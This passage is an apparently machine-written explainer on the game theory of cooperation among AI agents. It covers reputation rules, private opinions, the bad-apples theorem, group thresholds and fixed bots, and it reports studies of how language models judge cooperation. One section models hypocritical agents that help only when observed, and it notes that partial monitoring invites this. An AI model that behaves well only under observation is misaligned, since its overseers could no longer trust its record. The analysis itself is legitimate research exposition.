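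A rule can avoid both problems by taking into account whom the agent refused. The table compares four rules, all of which judge an agent good for helping a good partner and bad for refusing one. They differ only in how they judge conduct towards bad partners. The last column shows how often agents helped in simulations from *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025). The simulated population had 100 agents who held the same opinions of one another, help was worth five times what the helper gave up, and errors were rare.

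| Rule | Agent helps a bad partner | Agent refuses a bad partner | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | about 51% |
| Simple standing | good | good | about 75% |
| Stern judging | bad | good | about 96% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | about 24% |

Stern judging and simple standing do better because they let an agent refuse a defector without losing its good reputation. But they require more information. To decide whether agent A was right to refuse agent B, an observer has to know B's reputation, which may depend on whether B was right to refuse agent C, and so on. A central registry could spare observers from tracing this history by storing a current label for every agent, as long as whoever runs it applies the rule correctly to each new act.

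### When opinions are private

Without a registry, agents form their own opinions, and small mistakes can multiply. Suppose that in a population of conditional cooperators that use stern judging, a share d of opinions is mistakenly "bad" and the mistakes are independent of one another. An agent acts on its own opinion of its partner, and an observer approves only if it shares that opinion. The two disagree with probability 2d(1 − d), so this is the share of bad opinions after the next round of judging.

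If d starts at 1%, it roughly doubles each round at first, and after eight rounds it is close to one half, where it stays. Observers then consider half of all partners bad, so they approve of half of a defector's refusals. Conditional cooperators and defectors now have equally good reputations, with p and q both at one half, so dispositions are opaque again even though everyone sees every act.

*Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) studies what happens when an agent justifiably refuses to cooperate, but observers with a different opinion of the recipient think the refusal was unjustified and punish the agent. Image scoring is less vulnerable to this problem because observers judge only the act and need no opinion of the recipient.

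Pires and Santos add an artificial agent to a simulated population of people. People judge one another by a rule such as stern judging, but they judge the artificial agent only by whether it helped. The agent may run as many copies, all sharing one set of opinions. They report that even if people deal with it only occasionally, their opinions of one another become more alike and separate defectors from cooperators more clearly, and cooperation rises under most rules. But in the model, when the artificial agent makes a mistake about someone, every copy makes it.

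### Adding agents with fixed strategies

*Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2024) describes an earlier model in which everyone holds the same opinions. The benefit of help was only twice its cost, and most of the simulated population defected. When 4 of the 100 agents were programs that always acted as conditional cooperators, cooperation became common under image scoring, simple standing and stern judging. When the benefit was just 10% above the cost, a similar change under simple standing and stern judging required about 15 such programs.

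The fixed programs work by keeping the share of conditional cooperators from falling below the threshold. Other agents can also copy them. When Pires and Santos prevented this copying, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern, so part of it must come from the change in what each strategy earns.

A small number of programs that always refused to help were enough to destroy cooperation under every rule, even when help was very valuable. Programs that helped everybody didn't make the other agents more cooperative, because defectors exploited them.

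The programs' reputations also mattered. The conditional cooperators raised cooperation under all four rules, including shunning, when everyone considered them good whatever they did. When everyone considered them bad regardless, a small number of them still raised cooperation, but larger numbers reduced it because they refused to cooperate with one another and the rest of the population refused to cooperate with them. A general prejudice against AI agents could therefore reduce cooperation even if the agents were well disposed.

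### Language models as judges

In these simulations the modeller chooses the rule. Pires and colleagues tested which rules language models apply when they are not given one. They wrote 43,200 prompts and gave them to 21 models. Each prompt briefly described one person helping or refusing to help another, gave the model a prior opinion of the recipient, and asked whether the first person was good or bad.

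All the models except the small, early Llama 2 7B generally judged that helping a good recipient was good and refusing one was bad. They disagreed about bad recipients. Most approved of helping them but judged refusals by a mixture of image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models in most families were closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule.

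Pires and colleagues then simulated populations that used the models' judgments. Llama 3.3 70B's rule produced the most cooperation when everyone shared opinions but almost none when opinions were private, as the doubling of mistakes under stern judging would suggest. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule was close to image scoring and produced moderate cooperation in both cases. GPT-4o's average judgments looked close to simple standing, but it sometimes approved of people who refused to help good recipients, and cooperation under its rule was low. Excusing even a few unjustified refusals raises q, and this can reduce cooperation much more than the number of errors suggests.

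The judgments also depended on details that should be irrelevant. Nearly all the models judged people partly by gender and by the cultural background their names suggested, and the setting of the story had an even larger effect. When Pires and colleagues instructed some of the models to maximise cooperation, those models all moved towards image scoring. This shift would suit a population with private opinions but would lower cooperation in a population with a shared registry.

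The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and later models may judge differently. Also, the stories were about people, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a model would judge another AI agent.

### Cooperation without names

A record is useful only if an agent can connect it with the current partner. In an anonymous population, an agent doesn't know whom it has met, so it can't treat one partner differently from another. Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) showed that cooperation is possible even then if everyone is rational and patient. In their contagion strategies, an agent helps every partner until one refuses to help it, and then it refuses everyone. A single refusal therefore spreads until no one in the population helps.

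This threat deters a patient agent, because the collapse eventually reaches the agent that caused it. The number of refusing agents can at most double each round, so the collapse takes at least 10 rounds among a thousand agents and at least 20 among a million. The patience required therefore grows slowly with the size of the population.

Ellison himself pointed out the weakness of this arrangement. If even one agent always refuses to help, the collapse begins in the first round. Agents that expect such a defector have no reason to keep helping, since they will assume that refusals are already spreading.

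Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that no strategy can fix this in a large population. If each agent independently has some fixed probability of being a commitment type that always refuses to help, the share of rounds in which the other agents help falls to zero in every Nash equilibrium as the population grows. Neither greater patience nor better information about past acts changes this result. Even if everyone sees every act, an agent that can't recognise its partner can't direct help or punishment at anyone in particular.

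### Why a few defectors are enough

In the proof, a calculating agent secretly decides to imitate the commitment types by refusing in every round. If n of the other agents are true defectors, the population behaves exactly as it would with n + 1 true defectors and no imitator, so the imitator earns what a true defector would earn in that population.

The next step uses what Sugaya and Wolitzky call a smooth distribution of the number of defectors, in which n and n + 1 defectors are almost equally likely for every n. If each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of being a defector, the probabilities of exactly 100 and exactly 101 defectors are both about 4%. One extra defector hardly changes what the other agents can expect to see, so their behaviour can't depend much on whether it is there.

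To measure this, let Δ be the most that adding one defector can change the probability that the total number of defectors falls in any given set. When agents' types are independent, Δ equals the probability of the most likely total, which is about 1/√(2π × expected number of defectors) when the expected number is large. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the imitator's average earnings differ from a true defector's by at most Δ.

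In equilibrium, a calculating agent can't gain by imitating a defector, so true defectors earn at most Δ more than calculating agents. A calculating agent that helps earns less than a defector in the same population, because both face the same mix of partners and only the calculating agent gives up some of its payoff to help. Frequent help would widen this gap beyond Δ, so calculating agents can help only rarely.

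Payoffs in the running example range from −1 to 3, so a refusal gains 1/4 when they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Calculating agents can then help in at most a fraction 4Δ of rounds, plus Δ to allow for the chance that there are no defectors. The table shows this limit of 5Δ when each agent has a 1% chance of being a defector.

| Number of agents | Expected defectors | Δ | Calculating agents help in at most |
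|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | no limit |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.13 | 63% of rounds |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.04 | 20% of rounds |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 2% of rounds |

These are upper limits on cooperation. They depend on the expected number of defectors rather than their share. In a population of a million, reducing the share from 1% to 0.1% still leaves about 1,000 defectors, which limits cooperation to about 6%. The limit allows full cooperation only when agents expect fewer than about four defectors.

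Calculating agents still almost never help if the population contains other independent commitment types, such as programs that always help or always follow a contagion strategy.

### Populations of identical copies

Smoothness would fail, for example, if everyone knew that the number of defectors was even. One more defector would then be obvious, so Δ would be 1 and the bound would not limit anything. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention this case and call it artificial.

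A more realistic case is a population of AI agents that are all copies of one model, and are either all defectors or all willing to cooperate. The number of defectors is then zero or the whole population, and it could be one only if a single willing copy started to refuse everyone. Δ is again 1, so the theorem does not cover a population of identical copies. This is an inference from the definition of smoothness, and it doesn't show that such a population would cooperate.

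The exception is also fragile. If each copy's owner has an independent 1% chance of instructing it to refuse everybody, the number of defectors varies smoothly again, and calculating agents face the limits in the table even though they all run on the same model.

### What agents need to observe

In many markets, agents can see some of a partner's past behaviour. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, ask how much they need to see for cooperation to survive when a few agents are committed to fixed strategies. In their model, agents from an infinite population meet at random, and each privately observes a small random sample of its partner's past meetings.

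When agents see only their partner's own past acts, the outcome depends on g, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and l, the loss from cooperating with a defector. If g is greater than l, an agent gains more by defecting when its partner is more likely to cooperate. An agent that defects some of the time therefore does best to defect on partners with good records, so agents with bad records receive at least as much cooperation as those with good ones. Constant defectors then do better than everyone else, and defection is the only stable outcome in the basic model.

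If g is less than l, an agent benefits more from refusing when its partner is likely to refuse, and cooperation can survive as long as agents see a sample of at least two of their partner's past acts. They help a partner with no refusals in the sample and refuse a partner with two or more. After a single refusal, some agents help and others don't. If everyone overlooked one refusal, an agent could refuse occasionally at almost no risk, since partners would rarely see two refusals in the same sample. But if everyone punished a single refusal, each one would appear in several later samples and cause several more refusals, until hardly anyone helped.

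The donation game lies on the border, where g equals l. Cooperation is still an equilibrium there, but defection is the only evolutionarily stable outcome. An agent gains the same amount by refusing a partner whether that partner's record is good or bad, so it has no incentive to treat the two differently, which is also why image scoring fails.

Agents can get this reason if they also learn something about how the partner's earlier partners behaved. The table applies Heller and Mohlin's results to donation games in which agents see at least two past meetings.

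| What agents see of each past meeting | When stable cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| The partner's own act | never |
| Only whether both sides helped | if b is more than 2c |
| Both sides' acts | if b is more than 2c |
| The partner's act, but only if the other side helped | whenever b is more than c |

The running example meets all the conditions except the first. To see where 2c comes from, suppose agents can see only that a meeting went badly, as when two firms blame each other for a failed deal. In the example, an agent gains 1 by refusing and loses 3 when another agent refuses it. To deter it, each refusal must lead to an average of at least one third of a later refusal against it. But the failed meeting appears on both sides' records, so it causes at least two thirds of a refusal in total. Because this can be less than one, the chain of refusals can die out. If the benefit were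 1.5 instead of 3, deterrence would require two thirds of a refusal for each side, or four thirds in total, and refusals would spread through the population.

Hiding some acts removes this limit, although seeing both sides' acts does not. In the last row of the table, an agent's record never shows how it treated a partner that refused to help, so the agent can refuse likely defectors without damaging its reputation. A registry that worked this way would delete an agent's act from its record whenever its partner had refused to help.

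Agents might instead try to work out good and bad labels from the acts they see. Heller and Mohlin's results imply that this doesn't generally work once a few commitment types are present, because a limited sample of past acts doesn't contain enough information to recover the labels. Simple standing and stern judging therefore need someone to maintain the labels. Heller and Mohlin also let the share of commitment types shrink towards zero, so their results don't show whether cooperation would survive if, say, one agent in ten always refused to cooperate.

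### When agents can recognise one another

Agents that know whom they are dealing with can help cooperators and refuse defectors. For example, each pair can treat its meetings as a separate repeated game and ignore everyone else. Defectors elsewhere in the population then do no damage, but the chance that the same two agents meet again must exceed c/b, or one third, as for tit-for-tat. An agent that meets partners at random must therefore expect at least 5,000 more rounds in a population of 10,000, and at least 500,000 in a population of a million.

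Shared records remove this dependence on size. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, show that if agents recognise their partners and see everything that has happened, sufficiently patient agents can help one another and refuse to help known defectors, and the patience required doesn't grow with the population. Recognising partners works poorly in a large market without shared records, and by the earlier theorem, shared records don't work at all if agents can't recognise their partners.

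But recognition is not always enough. Under Sugaya and Wolitzky's condition, the others must also be able to hold a defector's earnings below the population average. If a defector always earns more than the average, calculating agents prefer to imitate it, and the proof for anonymous populations applies.

Rewards fail to sustain cooperation even when everyone sees who did what. Suppose agents choose whether to work on something that benefits everyone, and can also send one another money at a small transaction cost. Paying those who work only moves money from some agents to others, and a little is lost each time. An agent that neither works nor pays saves the effort and the money but still benefits from the others' work, so it always earns more than the average. In a large population with a smooth distribution of such agents, almost nobody works or pays.

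An involuntary fine can succeed where rewards fail, because it lowers the defector's earnings. Rewards can also work if everyone knows that a single payer has enough money and will pay them. For AI agents, the operator of a marketplace might be that payer. But if there are many payers, and each has a small independent chance of never paying, the rewards and the work both disappear.

Benefits that reach bystanders cause a similar problem. Suppose that in the running example, each act of help gives the partner 3 and every other agent an amount X, as might happen if an agent answers a query by publishing the result where everyone can read it. The others can refuse to help a defector directly, but they can't stop it from reading what they publish. Under Sugaya and Wolitzky's condition, patient agents who see everything can sustain cooperation if X is below (b − c)/2, which is 1 here. Above that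 limit, defectors always earn more than the average, and cooperation fails in a large population.

### Agents that behave well only when watched

A record shows how an agent behaves when others can see it. Ohtsuki and colleagues divide interactions into public ones, which others always see, and private ones, which others see with probability s. Honest agents help partners in good standing in both kinds of interaction, while hypocritical agents help them in public but refuse everyone in private. All agents in the model agree about reputations.

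In the running example, an honest agent would save 1 by refusing a good partner in private. With probability s, others would find out, and it would then lose 3 in each round until they saw it help again. If half of all interactions are public and s is 20%, others see 60% of its acts, so it would wait 1/0.6 rounds on average and lose 5 in total. A 20% chance of losing 5 is an expected loss of 1, which equals the gain from refusing. Honesty is therefore stable only if others see more than 20% of private acts.

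When a larger share of interactions is public, others must see more of an agent's private acts for honesty to be stable. They must see about 5% of private acts if one interaction in ten is public, and about 31% if nine in ten are. An agent that is often in public can quickly repair its reputation, so it has less to fear from exposure. Monitoring most of a market closely while leaving a small part nearly unobserved could therefore encourage hypocrisy in that part.

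Hypocrisy is also easier to sustain than honesty. Ohtsuki and colleagues examined 256 rules for judging others and found that 48 can make the hypocritical strategy stable, while only nine can stabilise the honest one. Constant refusal is stable under all 256. In the running example, when half of all interactions are public, hypocrisy is stable for any value of s, so a population can settle into it even when honesty would also be stable. Its members then have perfect public records but help each other only half the time.

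### Cheap new identities

An agent can also escape a bad record by taking a new name. Suppose agents can change names freely and conditional cooperators help newcomers. A defector that changes its name after every refusal always looks like a newcomer and gets help, so q rises to 1 and records no longer protect anyone. If conditional cooperators refuse newcomers, they keep defectors out, but they also turn away every new agent that would have cooperated.

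In 2001, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick examined an intermediate solution in which newcomers owe dues. In the running example, this might mean helping one partner without receiving help in return. An established agent that refuses to help a partner gains 1, but then has to start again under a new name and earns −1 instead of 2 in its next round, a loss of 3. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below one third, the same limit as for tit-for-tat.

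Honest newcomers must pay the same dues. If agents stay for ten rounds on average, about one in ten is new at any time, and average earnings fall from 2 to about 1.8. The loss is larger when agents stay for less time, and companies can start and stop copies of an AI agent cheaply. If copies ran only briefly, honest ones would spend much of their time paying dues, unless an identity system let each new copy inherit its owner's record.

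## How do group size and other kinds of agents change the threshold?

The threshold formula assumes that every agent is either a conditional cooperator or a defector and that agents meet in pairs. But developers train many AI systems to help whoever asks, so a population of AI agents may also contain unconditional cooperators. Many tasks involve more than two agents, and an agent that stops helping a group withdraws its help from everyone in it.

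### Agents that help everyone

Let u be the share of unconditional cooperators and x the share of conditional cooperators, with defectors making up the rest. Suppose a conditional cooperator recognises an unconditional cooperator as often as it recognises its own kind, so it helps both with probability p. Then

conditional cooperators earn x·p(b − c) + u(b − pc) − (1 − x − u)·q·c,

defectors earn x·q·b + u·b.

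Both types receive b from every unconditional cooperator they meet, so that amount cancels in the subtraction. The conditional cooperators' advantage is

x(b − c)(p − q) − u·c(p − q) − qc,

and setting it to zero gives

x* = qc / ((b − c)(p − q)) + u·c/(b − c).

The first term is the old threshold. The second is the increase due to unconditional cooperators, which equals half of u in the running example. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, a 20% share of unconditional cooperators raises the threshold from about 6% to about 16%. The threshold rises because conditional cooperators give up some of their payoff to help these agents and defectors don't. The reading rates cancel out of the second term, so better reading doesn't reduce it.

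The derivation assumes random pairing and fixed values of p, q and u. It also assumes that conditional cooperators treat unconditional cooperators as partners worth helping. If conditional cooperators helped unconditional ones only as often as they help defectors, the second term would vanish. If they always refused to help unconditional cooperators, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does, the threshold would fall below its old value.

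If unconditional cooperators make up too much of the population, conditional cooperators cannot reach the threshold. With perfect reading, the threshold in the running example is u/2, where u is the unconditional cooperators' share of the population, so conditional cooperators can reach it only if u is at most two thirds. They must therefore make up at least a third of all cooperators. This minimum equals c/b, the same share that tit-for-tat agents need to keep defectors out of a long repeated game.

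The assumption that u is fixed matters a great deal. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 again, in a population of 10% conditional cooperators, 20% unconditional cooperators and 70% defectors, conditional cooperators earn 0.53 per meeting, defectors 0.63 and unconditional cooperators −0.13. Under replicator dynamics, the share of unconditional cooperators shrinks quickly, which lowers the threshold. Once their share reaches about 9%, conditional cooperators earn as much as defectors, and after that conditional cooperators earn more. The higher threshold is a lasting obstacle only if the unconditional cooperators are commitment types, such as assistants whose developer keeps them helpful whatever they earn.

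Unconditional helpers don't readily evolve into conditional ones either. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes ten simulated populations that began by helping everyone and evolved for 1,000 generations without relatedness. In all ten, selection quickly reduced helping before any agent evolved to help conditionally.

### From pairs to groups

The running example extends to a group of n agents if each agent can spend 1 in a round to produce 3, which the other members share equally. With n = 2, this is the donation game. A strict version of tit-for-tat contributes in the first round, and afterwards only if everyone else contributed in the previous round.

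If a group contains even one defector, a strict agent contributes once for nothing and ends up 1 worse off than if it had defected. If all the others are strict agents, it earns 2 in each of T rounds, while a defector in its place would earn 3 once. Strict agents therefore do better when the chance that all n − 1 others are of their kind exceeds 1/(2(T − 1)). This is the threshold share for pairs, and in a randomly formed group the chance is x multiplied by itself n − 1 times. So

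x* for a group = (x* for a pair)^(1/(n − 1)).

| Group size | Threshold share, 10 rounds | Threshold share, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 24% | 7% |
| 5 | 49% | 27% |
| 10 | 73% | 56% |
| 40 | 93% | 87% |

Longer encounters help much less in large groups. Going from 10 rounds to 100 divides the threshold for a pair by eleven, but lowers the threshold for a group of 40 by only six percentage points.

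A more tolerant strategy lowers the threshold but lets defectors stay. Suppose groups of ten play 100 rounds and an agent keeps contributing as long as at least seven members, itself included, contributed in the last round. Such agents can spread once they make up 27% of the population, compared with 56% for the strict strategy. But a defector can benefit in every round without contributing if at least seven other members of its group contribute. The population then settles at about 61% conditional cooperators and 39% defectors. In a group, unlike in a pair, a conditional cooperator can punish a defector only by withholding its contribution from everyone.

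### The relatedness that rare reciprocators need

The first few conditional cooperators are far too few to meet any of these thresholds. When agents interacted in pairs, clustering solved this problem, because tit-for-tat agents needed only about 5% of their encounters to be with each other. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1988 that this solution fails in larger groups, because the effect of clustering shrinks rapidly as the group grows.

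Relatedness, r, is the chance that another member of a rare cooperator's group follows the same strategy. Suppose r is 10% and cooperation continues only if at least half the group contributes. If the members' strategies are independent, the chance that a cooperator's group reaches this level is about 0.8% in a group of ten and about one in a billion in a group of 40.

Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, reject the assumption of independence, which Boyd had used in 1988. Relatives tend to live near one another, so if two members of a group share a strategy through common descent, the others are more likely to share it too. This concentrates cooperators in a few groups. In the same example, the paper's formula gives a chance of 4% for a group of ten and 0.6% for a group of 40. Both are still low, but the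 chance for the larger group is several million times what independence implies.

Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, turn this into a rule for the relatedness that threshold strategies need in order to spread from rarity. Under their assumptions, the chance that at least a fraction θ of a rare cooperator's very large group shares its strategy is

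(1 − θ)^(1/r − 1).

A cooperator's average payoff over all possible groups must be positive. In the running example, this requires

(T − 1) × (1 − θ)^(1/r − 1) × (3θ − 1 + 3(1 − θ)r) > 1 − 3r.

The left-hand side is what the cooperator gains from continued cooperation after the first round, and the right-hand side is its average loss in the first round. The table gives the smallest r that satisfies the condition.

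| Share of contributors the strategy requires (θ) | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18% | 11% | 8% |
| 60% | 22% | 15% | 11% |
| 90% | 31% | 26% | 21% |

Above 33%, cooperators spread even without reciprocity, so a strategy that requires 90% participation gains little from being conditional unless the game is long. The figures are also a best case because they leave out competition within groups, which Schonmann and Boyd include and which raises the required relatedness.

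Schonmann and Boyd conclude that modest relatedness is enough for strategies that require only a small fraction of the group to cooperate. Cooperation is harder in the running example, because contributors lose money unless at least a third of the group contributes. If help were worth 16 times its cost and the strategy required only a fifth of the group to cooperate, a relatedness of about 3% would be enough over 100 rounds.

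For human foragers, Boyd and colleagues found that tolerant strategies could spread only if relatedness was at the high end of published estimates. Even then, cooperators ended up in the minority. Boyd and colleagues think that punishing non-contributors explains widespread human cooperation better than withdrawing help does. A firm could create the equivalent of high relatedness among AI agents by running copies of the same agent in teams.

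### Conditional cooperators in the laboratory

To measure how many people are conditional cooperators in groups, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) asked participants to state in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. *Nudge for (the Public) Good* describes a version in which each of four participants has 20 points, the experimenters double whatever the group contributes, and all four share the result equally. Each participant enters 21 numbers, one for each average from 0 to 20. The experimenters use one member's schedule to set that member's actual contribution, so participants have a reason to answer truthfully.

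About half of the participants in the 2001 experiment were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and about a third were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what others did. Later papers give similar shares. In the brain-stimulation experiment in *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, 53.6% of the sham group were conditional cooperators and 21.4% were free riders. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* was planned on the expectation, based on earlier work, that about 25% of participants would be free riders.

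These shares would easily support cooperation in pairs. In groups of four, however, if 21.4% of the population are free riders, random assignment puts at least one in 62% of groups. Average contributions in the sham group fell from 4.93 in the first round to 3.14 in the tenth. Participants initially expected others to give 6.18, so many conditional cooperators were probably disappointed at the start. Participants' expectations then fell faster than contributions did.

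Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) found that free riders only partly explain this decline. Most conditional cooperators are imperfect ones, who give somewhat less than they expect others to give. If a group has no free riders but every member gives 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall to 39% of their starting level by the tenth round. A majority of conditional cooperators therefore can't sustain contributions if each gives slightly less than the others.

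This disposition doesn't fit the two-type model, in which an agent either helps or refuses and p and q are constant. A developer may therefore need a separate test of whether an AI agent gives more when others do, and whether it fully matches them.

### Placing fixed agents among players who adapt

The fixed programs that Pires and Santos tested worked through reputation. Other researchers have asked whether fixed AI agents can make people more cooperative without reputation. In most of this work, the "people" are simulated players who change strategy according to what they earn.

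Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulate groups in which each member can put 1 into a pool. The pool is multiplied by a return M and shared equally among all n members. A contributor gets back M/n from its own contribution, so it recovers the full 1 only if M is at least n, which is 5 in a group of five. Hintze and Adami replace a share a of each player's neighbours with AI agents and compare three policies.

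In the first case, all AI agents must contribute. The critical return stays at 5, because an extra contribution raises everyone's earnings equally and the player still saves 1 by withholding its own.

Under the second policy, each player decides how often the AI agents around it contribute, and the contributions come out of the agents' payoffs. Players evolve to make the agents contribute and to withhold their own contributions, and the critical return does not change. *Study asks*, a Michigan State University news item on the research, describes this policy as making the situation worse. The preprint supports a milder reading, since the agents do contribute.

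Under the third policy, AI agents copy the player they are grouped with. A player that contributes now brings along a(n − 1) other contributions on average, so the critical return falls to

M ≥ n / (1 + a(n − 1)).

In groups of five, the critical return is 2.5 when AI agents make up a quarter of the neighbours and 1.67 when they make up half. With a return of 3, as in the running example, AI agents need to make up one sixth of the neighbours, and this share rises to nearly one third in very large groups.

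The mimics copy the player's probability of contributing in the same round, so they must know its disposition before it acts. Suppose they instead contribute with probability p alongside a contributor and q alongside a defector. The required share in groups of five becomes 1/(6(p − q)), which is 42% at p = 0.7 and q = 0.3. If p − q is below one sixth, even replacing all the neighbours with AI agents isn't enough.

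### Helping everyone or helping only cooperators

In Hintze and Adami's model, AI agents that always contribute never change what players do. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) reaches a different result with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Its "Samaritan" AI helps everyone, while its "Discriminatory" AI recognises cooperators perfectly and helps only them. The human players either help everyone or defect, and they change strategy by copying others.

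The intensity of selection, β, sets how much earnings matter when a player decides whether to copy someone. If the other player earns 1 less, the chance of copying is 48% at β = 0.1, which is almost random, 27% at β = 1, and less than 1% at β = 5.

Samaritan AI always cooperates, and it influences players only by giving them a cooperator to copy. It gives 3 to cooperators and defectors alike, so cooperators still earn 1 less than defectors. For a very large population in the running example, Booker and colleagues' equation implies that everyone ends up cooperating if the share of Samaritan agents exceeds 1 − e^(−β). That threshold is about 10% at β = 0.1, 63% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5.

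Discriminatory AI agents do what their partner does, so they influence humans by changing what they earn, not by setting an example to copy. A human cooperator receives 3 from each of these agents and a defector receives nothing. Cooperating therefore earns more than defecting if 3a > 1, or in general if a > c/b, where a is the agents' share of the population. β affects only how fast players respond. The table shows the share of human players who eventually cooperate, provided a few of them cooperate at the start.

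| Share of AI agents | Intensity of selection β | AI helps everyone | AI helps only cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 1 | 15% | 0% |
| 20% | 5 | 0.2% | 0% |
| 40% | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 1 | 39% | 100% |
| 40% | 5 | 0.5% | 100% |

Booker and colleagues found the same reversal in calculations for 100 human players, where chance also plays a part. Samaritan AI produced more cooperation than Discriminatory AI under weak selection but less under strong selection. On two kinds of network, Samaritan AI also did well under weak selection, but under strong selection it only slightly delayed or reduced defection.

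The advantage of Discriminatory AI depends on reading partners. If it helps cooperators with probability p and defectors with probability q, the required share rises from c/b to

a > c / (b(p − q)).

In the running example this share is 42% at p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, and 83% at p = 0.7 and q = 0.3. No share is enough if the gap between p and q is below one third. These figures are much higher than the threshold shares for conditional cooperators at the same rates, about 6% and 37.5%. The human players in this model can't refuse defectors, so only the AI agents can discriminate. If players could become conditional cooperators too, the fixed agents would only need to bring the total share of conditional cooperators above the ordinary threshold.

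Whether players can tell AI agents from humans also matters. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the published version of this research, reports that cooperation rises if players who can tell the difference ignore how much the AI agents earn. Samaritan agents earn little, so players who ignore earnings are more likely to copy them. In the earlier equation, if players copy AI agents half the time regardless of earnings, the share needed for full cooperation at β = 1 falls from 63% to 48%.

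### How many agents to deploy, and how strongly they should act

In those models everyone can meet everyone. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) instead places bots at random on a network where each member has k neighbours. Human-like players copy one another, slightly favouring neighbours who earn more, but in the basic model they never copy bots.

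Fu and colleagues compare two kinds of bot. One resembles tit-for-tat and cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. The other is neutral and changes nobody's earnings. They then calculate the minimum share of bots at which players cooperate more than half the time in the long run. For the first kind it is

(kc/b − 1) / (k − 1),

and for neutral bots it is this amount divided by c/b. If k is at most b/c, the network favours cooperation without bots.

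| Neighbours per member | Tit-for-tat-like bots needed | Neutral bots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 11% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 100 | 33% | 98% |

As the number of neighbours grows, the required share of tit-for-tat-like bots approaches one third, the same share required for Discriminatory AI in a population without a network. Neutral bots help in a different way, by taking up places next to players so that each player interacts with fewer others. Cooperators in these smaller neighbourhoods are better protected from defectors. This effect almost disappears when everyone has many neighbours.

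The strength of a bot's effect, Δ, is what a cooperator earns from meeting it minus what a defector earns. With four neighbours in the running example, the minimum share of bots is 1/(3(1 + Δ)). A neutral bot has Δ = 0 and a tit-for-tat-like bot has Δ = 2. A bot that helped everyone would give a cooperator 2 and a defector 3, so Δ would be −1 and no share of such bots would be enough. A bot that refused everyone would also have Δ = −1, since a cooperator would lose 1 to it and a defector would lose nothing. Bots that help everyone therefore have the same effect on players as bots that refuse everyone, as long as players don't copy bots.

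More bots aren't always better, because once they occupy most places they separate the players from one another. Cooperators then can't form clusters, and defectors have few cooperators to copy. In the running example with four neighbours, Fu and colleagues' formula gives the best share of bots as about 45% for tit-for-tat-like bots and 59% for neutral ones, and the tit-for-tat-like bots raise cooperation more than six times as much. The formula assumes weak selection and random placement, and it became less accurate in their simulations once bots outnumbered players. Their simulations with bots run by language models also showed a minimum share and a best share.

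### When unconditional help is useful

The models give different results for unconditional help mainly because they make different assumptions about how players change strategy. A fixed agent can change what cooperation earns, or it can serve as an example for players to copy. Unconditional help doesn't change how much players who help everyone earn relative to defectors, because both receive the same benefit. It lowers the relative earnings of conditional cooperators, who give up some of their earnings to return it. It can therefore promote cooperation only as an example, and only if players copy agents that earn less than they do. Players never copy the AI agents in Hintze and Adami's model or in Fu and colleagues' basic model. They do in Booker and colleagues' model, where earnings have little effect on whom they copy under weak selection.

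The same contrast appears in a bargaining game. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models a proposer who offers a receiver part of a sum, and both get nothing if the receiver rejects the offer. AI proposers that always offered half had no effect under the strongest selection tested. AI receivers that rejected anything less than half made everyone fair, but this took about 58 of them alongside 100 human receivers. Under weak selection, one such receiver was enough.

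An experiment with people gives some support for using agents that don't help unconditionally. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 participants played social dilemmas with language-model agents that could talk to them first. The agents were selfish, cooperative or fair, and only the fair ones drew as much cooperation as human partners did, even though they occasionally broke their promises. The case for Samaritan AI depends on people copying the agents' behaviour when they later deal with one another, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would.

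People's response to AI agents may also differ between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared about 600 participants in Japan with about 600 in the United States. The Japanese participants cooperated as much with AI agents as with humans, while the Americans cooperated less with AI agents. An example set by an AI agent might therefore influence people to different degrees in the two countries.

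Among AI agents, selection is likely to be stronger, since firms would have little reason to copy a set-up that helps others whether or not they help back. Agents that help everyone would benefit their partners directly, but they would make it harder for conditional cooperators to displace defectors.

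## Does it help if AI agents can inspect or simulate each other?

An AI agent's program determines what it will do, so inspecting the program can provide information that a record of past actions doesn't. Programs are easy to copy, send and run, so two firms could let their agents read or test each other's programs before either agent acts. People can't inspect each other this way, so Gauthier's cooperators had to rely on faces and conversation.

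### Programs that read each other

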